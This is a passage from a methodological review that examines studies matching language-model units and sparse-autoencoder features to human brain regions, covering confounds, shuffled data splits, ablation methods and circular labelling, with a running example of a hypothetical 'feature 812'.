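Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test, which they call alignment pattern analysis. A brain region resembles some regions more than others, and these relations are characteristic of it. For a region r, the alignment pattern is the list

[M(r, 1), M(r, 2), … , M(r, 19)]

where M(r, k) is the RSA or encoding score between region r in one person and region k in another. A model layer has a pattern too, which researchers obtain by putting the layer in the place of region r. They then correlate the layer's list with the region's.

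The patterns are stable across people. With RSA, the average correlation between a region's pattern in one person and the pattern from the others ranged from 0.68 to 0.91. In six of the 19 regions, the pattern also resembled the brain's physical wiring, as measured in scans of 1,065 other people, more than expected by chance.

No model reached the brain-to-brain level on this test. Models that had tied for a region often had quite different patterns, and the models with the highest ordinary scores often did not have the most brain-like patterns. V-JEPA 2 models did poorly for most regions. For most regions, few models were in the top group on both the score and the pattern.

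Höfling and colleagues argue that a good model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, should predict V1 better than it predicts later areas, which respond to more complex things. With encoding models, V-JEPA 2 predicted V1 and later areas about equally well. The model is therefore useful for predicting V1, but "V1 layer" would be a poor name for the layer that predicts it. The researchers think many middling scores may arise because brains and models both adapt to the regularities of natural scenes. The two may therefore share general-purpose representations but still solve particular tasks differently.

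The pattern test is still correlational, and it may be too strict for some purposes, because a layer could do the same job as V1 without having V1's relations to the rest of the brain. But it is an easy way to check a label. The team could correlate feature 812 with every region in the atlas and compare the results with the right temporoparietal junction's correlations with the same regions in other people. If the feature follows embedded clauses, it should match the language network more strongly than the junction does.

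### Shuffled data and simple confounds

Much of the dispute in language research concerns a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL matched the recordings best, and in one set it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the data. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the recordings better, and the researchers took this as evidence that the brain works by prediction. Even untrained models with random weights did surprisingly well.

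Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* and traced many of these results to how the original study had divided its data. In the main set, ten people read passages of three or four sentences, and each sentence had one brain response. Schrimpf and colleagues had used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences to the training or test data at random. Brain responses a few seconds apart tend to be alike, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If sentences 1 and 3 of a passage are in the training data, a regression can predict the response to sentence 2 simply because it belongs to the same passage.

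To measure this effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about words. It gives similar values to neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated values to sentences from different passages. With shuffled splits, this baseline matched or outperformed GPT2-XL on all three sets of recordings. With contiguous splits, which keep each passage entirely in either the training or the test data, the baseline scores zero by design. GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed significantly above zero.

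The change of method also affected which layers looked most like the brain. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best with shuffled splits, and the middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. Across its 48 layers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers summarized the activations. A team that used the shuffled scores to decide which layer to label would have chosen some of the layers that scored worst with contiguous splits. The link with next-word prediction no longer held either, since it wasn't significant in any of the three datasets among models that take context into account.

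Contiguous splits leave other confounds in place. Every passage has a first sentence and a last one, and every sentence has a length, so a regression can learn about both from some passages and apply them to others. Hadidi and colleagues built simple models from position and word rate (the number of words per scan or sentence). For the passages they added static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. They then calculated how much of the language model's success the simple model accounts for:

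share = 1 − [R²(simple and language model together) − R²(simple model)] / R²(language model)

For example, if the simple model explains 3.0% of the variance, the language model 3.2%, and both together 3.4%, the share is 1 − 0.4/3.2, or 87.5%.

| Recordings | Share from the wordless baseline, shuffled splits | Share from the simple model, contiguous splits |
|---|---|---|
| Passages (fMRI, 10 people) | Over 80% | Over 85% |
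| Single sentences (electrodes on the brain, 5 people) | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Stories (fMRI, 5 people) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

In the passage data, adding GPT2-XL to the simple model significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels. Position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could explain.

The same group, Feghhi and colleagues, had reported the main pattern two years earlier. In the two experiments that make up the passage data, they found that sentence length and position accounted for 39% and 61% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained, and that adding static word vectors raised these figures to 81% and 90%. They also worked out how an untrained network comes to reflect sentence length. An early step shifts the average of the network's values from zero to slightly above zero. When researchers add up the activations over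 a sentence, this surplus grows with each word.

The same problem would affect feature 812. A feature has a value for every word, but a scan may cover several words, so the team must combine the values. SAE features are usually zero or positive, so a sum tends to grow with the number of words, whatever the feature represents. An average avoids this but may miss other things. The choice can greatly affect the results. In the passage data, models that use only earlier words significantly outscored models that use words on both sides in 51% of comparisons when researchers took the activations at the end of each sentence, but in under 10% when they used a sum or an average.

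Position may be more than an artefact, however. In the single-sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and earlier research linked this rise to people building up the sentence's meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a response to position from a response to content that changes with position, and neither can a team that uses these recordings to name a feature.

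### What survives better controls

The 2025 preprint of this work had a stronger title, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed it in his *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that nobody should use shuffled splits for such data but worried that readers would reject the whole field. He listed many studies that had avoided the mistake. Some of them also found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores, including one with fMRI recordings from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95. He considered the preprint's three sets of recordings small and rather odd, since most of the material is short and artificial compared with the stories other laboratories use.

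Nastase also raised a problem for anyone who combines localizers with encoding models. A voxel that responds strongly to every sentence easily passes the language localizer, but its response hardly differs from one sentence to the next, so an encoding model has almost nothing to predict. The published article describes this as a limitation and restricts its conclusions to the three sets. It also reports that only one of 28 studies using other recordings had shuffled its splits.

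AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, used stricter methods. They held out whole topics or stories, and checked that scores fell when they gave the model random strings of words or word fragments instead of the real text. In the passage data, holding out topics halved the raw score of trained models, and untrained models still scored about half as much as trained ones. Hadidi and colleagues would attribute the untrained models' scores to position and word count. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute them to how the architecture combines information across words, but they also found that word-position signals raised these scores, so the two explanations overlap.

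Another control is to change what the model learns from. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared 19 models trained on text with models that had the same architecture and training objective but were trained on protein sequences. Only the models trained on human language correlated with the brain data, which is evidence against the idea that any network with the right design would match it. The correlations remained when Parra reduced the number of dimensions and when he used two other measures of similarity.

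Two details make the result less reassuring. First, Parra used the same passage recordings in which position and length account for so much, and found that the correlations depended on the models having position signals. This would be expected if Hadidi and colleagues' explanation were right, though people also need word order to understand a sentence. Second, one of the further measures was a version of centred kernel alignment, which compares similarities between stimuli much as RSA does. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the standard version gave random strings about the same score as real text.

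### Removing the match from a model

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) went beyond correlation by changing the match between model and brain and seeing what else changed. They started with three small language models (versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama) and brain recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio programme. They continued training each model on the same text with two objectives. The first was to keep predicting words well. The second was to make the model's activations less useful for predicting the brain recordings. An added output layer learned to predict the recordings, while the rest of the model received that layer's error signal with the sign reversed.

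Merlin and Toneva put a control group of models through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order, so that the training had no real match to remove. They compared a pair of models only if both predicted words equally well and the "brain-misaligned" one had a significantly lower brain score. They then tested each pair on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language.

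Overall, the brain-misaligned models did significantly worse. The effect was clearest for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the radio stories, where the procedure had removed less of the match. Averaged across models and recordings, the losses in individual areas such as grammar and meaning were not significant. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better. These outperformed the controls in every setting, but in some settings the original models did better still.

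Models trained to match recordings from language regions less closely did worse on language tests. This is the best evidence against the view that brain scores reflect only scanner drift, because removing a pure artefact should not damage a model's grasp of language. But it doesn't identify the information the models lost. The training could have removed information about word position, sentence length or the meanings of single words, and losing any of these might hurt performance on the tests. The tests also train a small classifier to read answers from the model's activations, so they measure the information a model carries more than the information it uses. And since the training targets the match with language regions as a whole, the result doesn't support a label for any particular feature.

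### Which abilities brain scores follow

If a match with the language network reflected understanding in general, brain scores should keep rising as models become more capable. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with eight sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, using published copies from 34 stages of training. Brain scores stayed near the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens (words or pieces of words), rose sharply, peaked at about 8 billion, and then stayed roughly level until training ended at 300 billion.

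This curve followed the models' formal competence, meaning their command of grammar and other rules of the language, which also levelled off early. It followed functional competence less closely, which includes world knowledge, social reasoning and common sense, and which kept improving long after the brain scores had levelled off. The link between brain scores and next-word prediction held only for about the first 2 billion tokens of training. In larger models, brain scores late in training correlated negatively with how well the models predicted people's reading times.

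The result fits Fedorenko's account of the language network as a system for language and not for thought in general. It also limits what we can learn about a capable model from a match with that network, since the abilities that distinguish it from a weak model hardly affect its score. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest comparing models with the theory-of-mind and multiple-demand networks instead.

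AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that larger models did not reliably match brain activity better when they used the same number of units from each model. In *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024) had found that similarity to the brain rose with model size and the amount of training data across 23 models. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which AlKhamissi and colleagues found to be worse than encoding models at telling real text from random strings. That may explain part of the disagreement, which remains unresolved.

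Researchers can also identify which words produce a match. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) estimated how much each word in the text contributes to a model's brain score and to its next-word predictions. Both depend heavily on recent words, but next-word prediction also gives extra weight to the opening words, while the brain score depends on a wider range of recent words. The same layer can therefore predict both brain activity and the next word well while relying on different parts of the text for each. For feature 812, a similar analysis could show whether the match depends on what the characters believe or on the word "that".

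### What a match must rule out

Some researchers label individual model features based on statistical matches with brain regions. Before a team writes that feature 812, for example, corresponds to a patch of cortex, it should rule out several other explanations for the correlation.

Chance and timing are the easiest explanations for a match to rule out. Researchers can do so by repeating the test with new volunteers and with whole stories not used in the search.

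It should then subtract the simple confounds. Suppose that feature 812 correlates at 0.30 with the patch, and that the number of words per scan correlates at 0.50 with both. The correlation that remains after allowing for word count is

(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.07

so most of the apparent match would be due to word count. The team should do the same for position in the story and for the individual words that activate the feature. If the remaining correlation is close to zero, the team can't conclude that the feature is unrelated to beliefs, because stories may mention beliefs most often in their longest sentences. It needs stories in which length and beliefs vary separately.

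The match also has to be specific to both the region and the feature. If feature 812 matches thirty other regions equally well, the match doesn't support this region's label over theirs. The alignment pattern test would reveal that problem. If two hundred other features match the region as well as feature 812 does, the team has no reason to single it out. Höfling and colleagues' method of resampling the volunteers would show which features are effectively tied. Features from an untrained copy of the model should also match less well. Otherwise, the label would describe something the model had before it learned any language.

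Finally, the match should hold under reasonable changes of method, such as averaging the feature's activity over words instead of summing it. If it does, the team can fairly say that feature 812 corresponds to the patch for stories of this kind. The binary and decimal numbers would also pass most of these tests, so "corresponds" can only mean that the feature and the patch rise and fall together for nontrivial reasons.

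## Studies that name model units by the brain regions they match

Some research teams match part of a model to part of the brain, then use what neuroscientists believe about the brain region to say what the part of the model does. Others work in the other direction and use labelled model features to describe voxels. The most useful thing to know about such a study is where its labels came from. In several studies, the researchers supplied the labels before making any comparison with a brain.

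### Toneva and Wehbe's two conditions

Toneva and Wehbe warned about reverse inference in 2019, when hardly anyone was using brain regions to interpret language models. To guard against it, they required either a well-studied region or a measured overlap with a specific process, and they used both conditions in their paper.

For the well-studied regions, Toneva and Wehbe relied on an experiment by Lerner and colleagues, in which people listened to disconnected words or to whole sentences and paragraphs. Some areas responded consistently to both kinds of material, while others, called the context areas here, responded consistently only to the longer passages. Toneva and Wehbe preferred this result to any theory of language in the brain because researchers didn't agree on a theory. Fedorenko's laboratory later dropped the angular gyrus, one of the context areas, from the language network, but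 this doesn't affect the description "responds only to connected language", which reports an experimental result.

Eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book in a scanner, one word every half second. Toneva and Wehbe extracted activations from each of the four models for the latest word alone and for the latest ten words. In three of the models (ELMo, BERT and Transformer-XL), the ten-word activations predicted activity in parts of the context areas, while the single-word activations mostly predicted activity in areas that also respond to isolated words. They concluded that the middle layers of these models combine information from earlier words with information about the latest one.

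This use of a brain label is sound, mainly because the researchers controlled the model's input. When the model receives only one word, its activations can't contain information about the words before it. If adding the nine preceding words improves the prediction of a brain area's activity, those words are probably the reason, whatever the area is called.

The researchers' conclusion about the fourth model, USE, is weaker. They inferred that its ten-word activations hold only long-range information, because these activations predicted few of the context areas and little of the rest. But USE builds its output from an average over all the words, including the most recent one, so the low scores may only mean that USE predicts brain activity poorly.

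For the condition about overlapping responses, Toneva and Wehbe used magnetic recordings of brain activity, which are fast enough to follow single words. From about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, its number of letters and ELMo's representation of it both predicted some of the same signal over the visual cortex. They concluded that ELMo's representation contains information about word length, which they already knew, and presented the result as a proof of concept.

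The inference about word length is safe because word length can be measured directly. A researcher could therefore test whether ELMo's activations predict it, with little need for brain recordings. Toneva and Wehbe turned to brain recordings to study aspects of language that are hard to measure in a text, such as high-level meaning. These aspects usually have no independent measurement to compare with the model, so an interpretation has to rely on the region's function being well understood.

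They also tried a check that doesn't depend on any region's name. In BERT, a mechanism called attention determines how much each word draws on the others. Replacing the learned attention in one of the first six layers with equal attention to every word made that layer better at predicting brain activity. The altered models then did significantly better than the original on 8 of 13 grammar tests, but which altered model did best varied by test. The version with layer 6 altered did best on four, and the version with layer 2 altered fell from 79% to 72% on one kind of relative clause. The result suggests that brain recordings can help identify useful changes to a model, but it doesn't show what any layer does.

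### Names from an automatic tool

Sun and colleagues set out in 2024 to link groups of units, not just layers, to brain networks. They used existing scans of 59 people listening to one spoken story, and gave the same story to BERT and the first three generations of Llama. They counted 9,216 units in BERT and 131,072 in each Llama model.

They calculated each unit's time course by averaging its activity over the words heard during each scan and allowing for the slow blood response. They then looked for 64 patterns over time that could be combined, a few at a time in a weighted sum, to approximate each unit's activity. The patterns accounted for about 60% of the variance in BERT's units and 50% in Llama's. Regressing each voxel on the 64 patterns produced a brain map for each pattern. Kong and colleagues' toolbox compared each map with 17 standard networks and returned the names of those that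 overlapped. They assigned each unit to the pattern with the largest weight in its sum. In a Llama model, each pattern's network names therefore apply to about 2,000 units on average.

The names come only from the comparison with the atlas, and they describe where in the brain a pattern predicts activity. Most maps overlapped with several networks, and the Llama 3 pattern named both "language" and "salience" is typical. A neuroscientist could read such a list of names as a description of a brain map, but it has no clear meaning as a description of what 2,000 units do, because the atlas doesn't show which of the functions the units perform or whether they perform some combination of them.

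Patterns with identical names also behaved quite differently. Each model had three to six patterns that went with more activity in the lateral visual network and less in the language network. If the shared names reflected a shared function, these patterns should rise and fall at similar points in the story. In Llama 3, which had the most consistent set, the average correlation between them was 0.24, and two patterns with that correlation share only about 6% of their variation. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a balance between specialization and diversity. We would also expect low correlations if the names were too coarse to identify functions.

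Sun and colleagues also suggest a function for the units behind these patterns. The units lie mostly in Llama 3's deeper layers, which they connect with evidence that people represent visual imagery at a high level of language processing. This is a reverse inference of the kind Poldrack criticized, because it infers imagery from activity in visual cortex and then extends that inference to the model. It satisfies neither of Toneva and Wehbe's conditions, since the study has no measure of imagery, and visual cortex is much better understood when people look at things than when they listen to a story. An easy first test would be to collect the passages in which the patterns are most active and check whether they describe visible scenes. Sun and colleagues leave it to future work to identify what the units respond to and to repeat the analysis on more than one story.

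Several of the same researchers have since avoided the problem. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a standard fMRI technique to find groups of units that are active together, and numbered the groups rather than giving them labels from brain imaging. Disabling certain groups, which typically contained under 2% of the units, badly damaged the models. Their main evidence that these groups resemble brain networks is that the same groups recurred across different texts. This happened often in GPT-2 but hardly at all in the largest model they tested.

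### Agreement with a map of meaning in the brain

The study by Guo and two co-authors is closer to the case of feature 812, because they used SAE features and wrote down their predictions about the brain before looking at the results. But their labels came from GPT-4 rather than from the brain. They gave GPT-4 the 20 words that activated each feature most, with a few words of context, and it classified the feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to prediction, or other. Two graduate students checked a sample of 500 features and disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of them. The team then divided the semantic features into five kinds of meaning.

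The predictions came from three earlier research programmes: Binder and colleagues' review of 120 imaging studies, Huth and colleagues' map of responses to spoken stories, and Deniz and colleagues' comparison of listening with reading. Pairing five kinds of meaning with five brain regions gives 25 combinations, of which the team marked ten as predicted.

| Kind of meaning | Regions predicted to match best |
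|---|---|
| Concrete things and living beings | Posterior temporal cortex, angular gyrus |
| Events | Posterior temporal cortex, inferior frontal cortex |
| Emotion | Anterior temporal cortex, dorsomedial prefrontal cortex |
| Social and mental | Inferior frontal cortex, anterior temporal cortex |
| Places | Angular gyrus, posterior temporal cortex |

They tested the predictions on scans of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. For each combination of feature kind and brain region, an encoding model predicted the region's activity from those features alone. Seven combinations were significant after correction for multiple tests, and six of these were among the ten predicted, compared with about three expected by chance. The rank correlation between the predicted and observed maps was 0.72, which is high because yes-or-no predictions could reach only about 0.85 even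 if they were all correct. In pairwise comparisons with unpredicted combinations, the predicted ones scored higher about 92% of the time.

The team applied its rule for the predicted map inconsistently. A combination was supposed to be marked if at least two of the three programmes supported it, but the map marks events in inferior frontal cortex, for which the team lists only one programme. The map also leaves out social meaning in dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, although the team cites two programmes that linked social content to medial prefrontal or medial frontal cortex and accepted similar wording as support for emotion in that region. With only 25 combinations, changing two could move the correlation noticeably in either direction.

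We would expect this agreement even if the model and the brain handled social material in completely different ways. GPT-4 called a feature "social" because it was active on words about people and their thoughts, and earlier brain research called a region "social" because it responded to similar material. Both should therefore become more active when the stories turn to people and their thoughts, which would make them correlate. A reader who marked the social passages in each story would also produce a signal that matched those regions.

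The test could still have failed, and a poor correlation would have suggested that the labels or the map were wrong. The result is therefore some evidence that GPT-4's labels are accurate. But it supports them only on the weakest reading of "performs F", which is that the feature responds to F-related input. It can't show that a "social" feature helps the model reason about people.

Guo's team compared the SAE features with people's ratings of single words, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the predicted map. The team takes this as evidence that SAE features capture meaning in context. That may well be right, but the ratings covered only concreteness, two aspects of emotion and how social a word is, with nothing for places or events, so they were unlikely to reproduce the whole map. A fairer comparison is with a method that describes each passage by its answers to about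 100 plain-English questions, which predicted overall brain activity about as well as the semantic features did (0.278 against 0.285). Human categories therefore seem to be enough for much of the match with brain activity.

The team also checked GPT-4's labels by having Claude 3 Opus, a model from a different company, classify 200 features, and the two agreed well. The researchers acknowledge that this shows only that the labels are reproducible, and that language models could share a blind spot. They consider their strongest check without a language model to be one that used categories based on how people describe objects, which gave a correlation of 0.54.

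One of their example features shows how such a blind spot might look. It was active in "she believed that he", "they wanted to help", "he thought about her", "she decided to tell" and "they agreed to meet". The human verdict was that it clearly represents mental states. But in four of the five phrases the verb comes just before "that" or "to", so the feature might instead track verbs that introduce another clause. The same alternative explanation cast doubt on the label of feature 812.

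### Axes that contain their own labels

In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) tried to define directions using brain recordings instead of human categories. Andric started with magnetic brain recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories and measured how closely the signals at different sensors were synchronized. The goal was an atlas with one entry per word, from which an algorithm could extract independent axes.

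Single recordings are too noisy to give a reliable entry for each word. Andric therefore fitted a regression that predicts the brain state s from three properties of the text: the word's frequency, its part of speech, and how much a GPT model's internal state changed when the word arrived. If x is the list of these properties, including values at short delays, the regression has the form

s ≈ Wx + c

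and the atlas entry for a word is the average of Wx + c over all its occurrences. The entries contain predicted brain states, not measured ones. The recordings determine the weights W, so they influence how the three properties are combined. But two words whose values of x are the same on average get the same entry, however differently people's brains responded to them.

Andric extracted 20 axes from this atlas and named each after the word property it correlated with best. One axis correlated at 0.51 with word frequency and became the frequency axis. Others became the axes for nouns versus verbs, function words (such as "the") versus content words, and living versus non-living things. Rebuilding the atlas without one of its inputs shows how much these names depend on the choice of inputs.

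| Left out of the atlas | Correlation of the rebuilt axes with the originals |
|---|---|
| Change in the GPT model's state | 0.82 to 0.95 for the four named axes |
| Part of speech | Below 0.3 for the axes linked to part of speech |
| Word frequency | 0.19 for the frequency axis |

The frequency axis almost disappears when word frequency is not an input. Andric acknowledges this more candidly than most researchers in the area do, calling the axis "supervised rather than emergent" and not counting the part-of-speech labels as primary evidence either.

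Andric cites the high correlations in the top row as a reason to worry less about circularity. They do show that the axes don't come from GPT. But the rebuilt atlas in that row used only word frequency and part of speech, and it still reproduced between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the variation in each of the four axes, including the axis for living things, which seems to be about meaning. Andric checked that this axis's label holds after controlling for a word's frequency, predictability and length, but didn't control for part of speech.

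Steering gives separate evidence about the model. Andric trained a second regression to predict the axes from the activations of TinyLlama, a small language model, and then added the frequency direction to a middle layer while the model generated text. This shifted the model's word choice by 0.92 standard deviations along the frequency scale and made its text slightly more predictable. A random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that the direction influences word frequency in TinyLlama, and it would be equally good without any brain data. The same axis had no effect in GPT-2.

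To show that the brain recordings contribute something, Andric compared this direction with two made from text alone. One, from a regression on word frequency, moved the model's words the wrong way. The other was the average difference in activations between the 50 most frequent and 50 least frequent words. It produced a larger shift than the brain-based direction (1.67 standard deviations) but didn't make the text more predictable. Andric suggests that the brain recordings filter out statistical relationships that don't affect the model's behaviour. The brain-based direction may instead benefit from the other ingredients of the atlas. Repeating the whole procedure with the brain recordings in scrambled order would distinguish these explanations, because it would remove only the information from the brain.

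### Naming voxels after model features

Other researchers use labelled model features to explain the brain. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026), for example, uses high-resolution brain scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences. For each voxel, a regression chose an average of about 18 SAE features out of 32,000 from the language model Gemma 2. The researchers had labelled the important features by hand from the passages that activate them most.

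They validated the method on voxels that an earlier study had described using the same scans. Voxels that the earlier study associated with abstract meanings responded more to sentences that activated a feature labelled "emotions" and less to sentences that activated one labelled "scenery". This agrees with the earlier description, but both studies used the same sentences and brain data, so the test would probably not have revealed an error in that description caused by the choice of sentences.

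Lepori and colleagues then examined voxels that nobody had described. One group of 32 voxels tracked features for people, emotions and pronouns. A wider search found more voxels with the same profile in five of the eight volunteers, and 143 of the 178 voxels (80%) lay inside a standard theory-of-mind area at the left temporoparietal junction. Only 23% of the voxels that the same features predicted well but in a different way lay inside that area. Lepori and colleagues call the population "people-centered" rather than "theory-of-mind", as many researchers would have, because they had not run a theory-of-mind localizer on these volunteers. The team in the running example gave feature 812 the stronger name on similar evidence.

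In the same study, features chosen to predict a voxel in one language area predicted voxels in other language areas almost as well as voxels in the same area (average scores of 0.50 and 0.51). A match with one of these areas therefore gives little reason to name a feature after that area rather than another.

The other finding concerns feature 44, one of the two features that the regressions chose most often for the language network. It is active on the first token of a text, whatever its topic. Because the researchers averaged each feature over the whole sentence, its value was higher for sentences with fewer tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so those with fewer tokens had fewer rare words that the model split into pieces. The average therefore contained information about how hard a sentence was, which brains respond to. A team that borrowed labels from an atlas would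 have found a strong, repeatable match in eight people and labelled a feature that marks the start of the text as a language feature.

### Textbook labels as a test of new ones

Two studies of vision label brain activity on a larger scale. In *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026) used LLaVA, a model that takes in both images and text, to predict the activity of about 83,000 voxels. For each voxel and image, they found the parts of the image that mattered most to the prediction, converted LLaVA's representation of those parts into words, and had another language model summarize the words.

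*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) trains SAEs on fMRI recordings instead of a model's activations. It then uses language models to caption the images that most activate each pattern of voxels and to propose what those images have in common. This produces thousands of labelled patterns, such as "surfing" and "tooth brushing".

Both teams support their methods partly by showing that the results match what neuroscientists already believe. Grosbard and colleagues report that the fusiform face area responds to faces and upper bodies, and that a well-known place area responds to kitchens and landscapes. Wasserman and colleagues report similar agreement for several regions. They also had a language model judge whether each concept fits the region's known role, and they argue that agreement with established functions makes the new findings more credible.

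This labelling process is circular. People and language models name a model's features from text or images, researchers use those features to label voxels, and they trust the labels because they match the region's textbook label. If someone then uses the region to name a feature in another model, every step has a check, but none of the checks would reveal an error in the textbook label.

If Ritchie and colleagues are right that the fusiform face area handles information that matters for dealing with other people, the label "faces" is wrong, but this procedure would not reveal the error. In ordinary photographs, such information nearly always comes with a face. A model feature for people would predict the area's responses well, a language model would describe the images as showing people and faces, and the result would agree with the label.

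Descriptions of single voxels show how loose the agreement can be. Grosbard and colleagues say that the voxels they sampled in the face area are all face-selective but respond to different properties. They describe one as responding to uniforms and to people seen through glass or windows, and another to facial features, hair, glasses and "dynamic water activities". Defenders of face specificity and of the behavioural account would both count the first voxel as confirmation. The former can say that uniforms come with faces, and the latter that a uniform matters because it tells the viewer who someone is and how to deal with them.

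Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method that correctly identifies what voxels do agrees with the textbook 95% of the time, and a method that only picks up whatever tends to appear alongside the true cause agrees 80% of the time. Agreement then favours the correct method by a Bayes factor of about 1.2, which is very weak evidence. Agreement would be much stronger evidence against a method that produced labels at random, so these checks are useful for finding out whether the software works at all.

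Grosbard and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They criticize earlier studies for testing detailed descriptions of voxels only against the known preference of the surrounding region. For their own test, they edited photographs to add or remove the supposed cause of a voxel's response, and their model's predicted response changed in the expected direction. Nobody was scanned while viewing the edited photographs. As they acknowledge, the test establishes causes in the model, whose relation to the brain is still correlational.

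BrainExplore also relies on predicted responses, using another model to predict scans for about 120,000 additional images that no volunteer had seen. Adding these scans raised the number of concepts that fitted at least one pattern well from 11 to 207 with one standard method of finding patterns. The extra data may simply have reduced the noise, but some of the new patterns may describe the predicting model better than they describe the brain, because predicted scans can contain only what that model extracts from an image. Wasserman and colleagues guard against this by also checking their explanations against measured scans, and they say that new findings will need targeted experiments.

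If a brain atlas adopted the "surfing" pattern, a later team could match an image model's feature to it and report that brain data support the name, even though the name came from a language model's description of photographs. Scanning new volunteers while they look at surfers, empty waves and people in wetsuits on dry land would give the label some support that didn't come from a model.

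## Brain-imaging localizer tests applied to language models

Some researchers run a functional localizer, a test neuroscientists use to find a brain region, on a language model instead of matching the model's activity to brain recordings. They select the units that pass the test most clearly and ablate them to see which abilities suffer. This loosens premise 1 of the label transfer argument, because the units only have to pass the test used to find the brain region, not follow that region's activity. The ablation bears on one of the stronger readings of "performs F", that the model needs the units for F.

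### The language localizer

Before their work on how brain scores change during training, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the localizer that compares sentences with nonwords on ten language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords from the human experiments, cut to at most twelve tokens, and recorded the output of every layer at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, this gives 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 units in all. For each unit they calculated

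t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activity on sentences and on nonwords, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A given difference therefore counts for more if the unit's activity varies little within each condition. The 1% of units with the highest t became the model's "language network".

The team set these units to zero and tested the models on three collections of language tasks, two of them mainly about grammar. Removing only the top 0.125% lowered the scores by 0.8 standard deviations, while removing as many random units lowered them by only 0.1. Without its top 1%, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% was removed.

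The selected units also responded to new material much as the human language network does. They were most active on sentences, less active on scrambled words and on sentences with nonwords in place of the content words, and least active on scrambled nonwords. They also responded more strongly to sentences than to sums or computer code. The comparison with scrambled words matters because of a flaw in the localizer. A nonword usually takes several tokens, so a string cut to twelve tokens will often end partway through a nonword, and a unit could be selected only because it responds more strongly to whole words than to fragments. Such a unit would respond as strongly to scrambled words as to sentences, since both consist of whole words.

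The evidence from brain recordings is weaker. Very small sets of language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random sets of the same size, but with the full 1% of units, the difference was no longer significant in either set of recordings. A regression with more than a thousand units can probably predict about equally well whichever units it is given.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried localizers for two other human brain networks. For the multiple-demand network they compared hard sums with easy ones, and for the theory-of-mind network they compared ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories. The ablations had the expected effect in only three of ten models for the multiple-demand network and four of ten for the theory-of-mind network.

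### Zero, mean and swap ablation

Hanna and colleagues object that zero is a bad replacement for a unit's activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit's activity is 5.4 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4.6 when it is singular, and never falls outside this range. Given "The keys on the cabinet", the model should continue with "are".

| Ablation | New value | What a wrong answer would suggest |
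|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Later layers rely on the unit, perhaps only on its being near 5 |
| Mean | 5.0, the unit's average | The model needed the unit's information about this sentence |
| Swap | 4.6, taken from "The key on the cabinet" | The unit's information about number affects the choice of verb |

This unit is never zero in ordinary use, so zeroing it could ruin the output even if the unit had nothing to do with grammar. Replacing its value with an average is safer, but the average can also be an unusual value. A swap uses the unit's real value on a similar input.

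Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and other researchers have found that merely storing their values imprecisely does serious damage to the model. Hanna and colleagues also argue that a search for differences in activity will tend to find these units, so AlKhamissi's team may have broken the models without finding a language network.

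The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies their averages and standard deviations by 20, which leaves t unchanged, so size alone doesn't get a unit selected. Outliers could still pass by responding consistently to sentences, and a random 1% of units would miss most of them. Hanna and colleagues did not check whether the selected units include any outliers. Comparing the selected units with unselective ones that have equally large activations would answer the question.

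### Circuits for grammar and reasoning

Hanna's team looked for separate language mechanisms with a different method, based on circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough for a task. To find one, the researchers estimated how much swapping each connection's activity would change the answer. They then kept the most influential connections until these alone preserved at least 85% of the model's performance, with everything else swapped. They measured this by

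share preserved = (circuit − fully swapped model) / (intact model − fully swapped model)

where each term is a score on the task.

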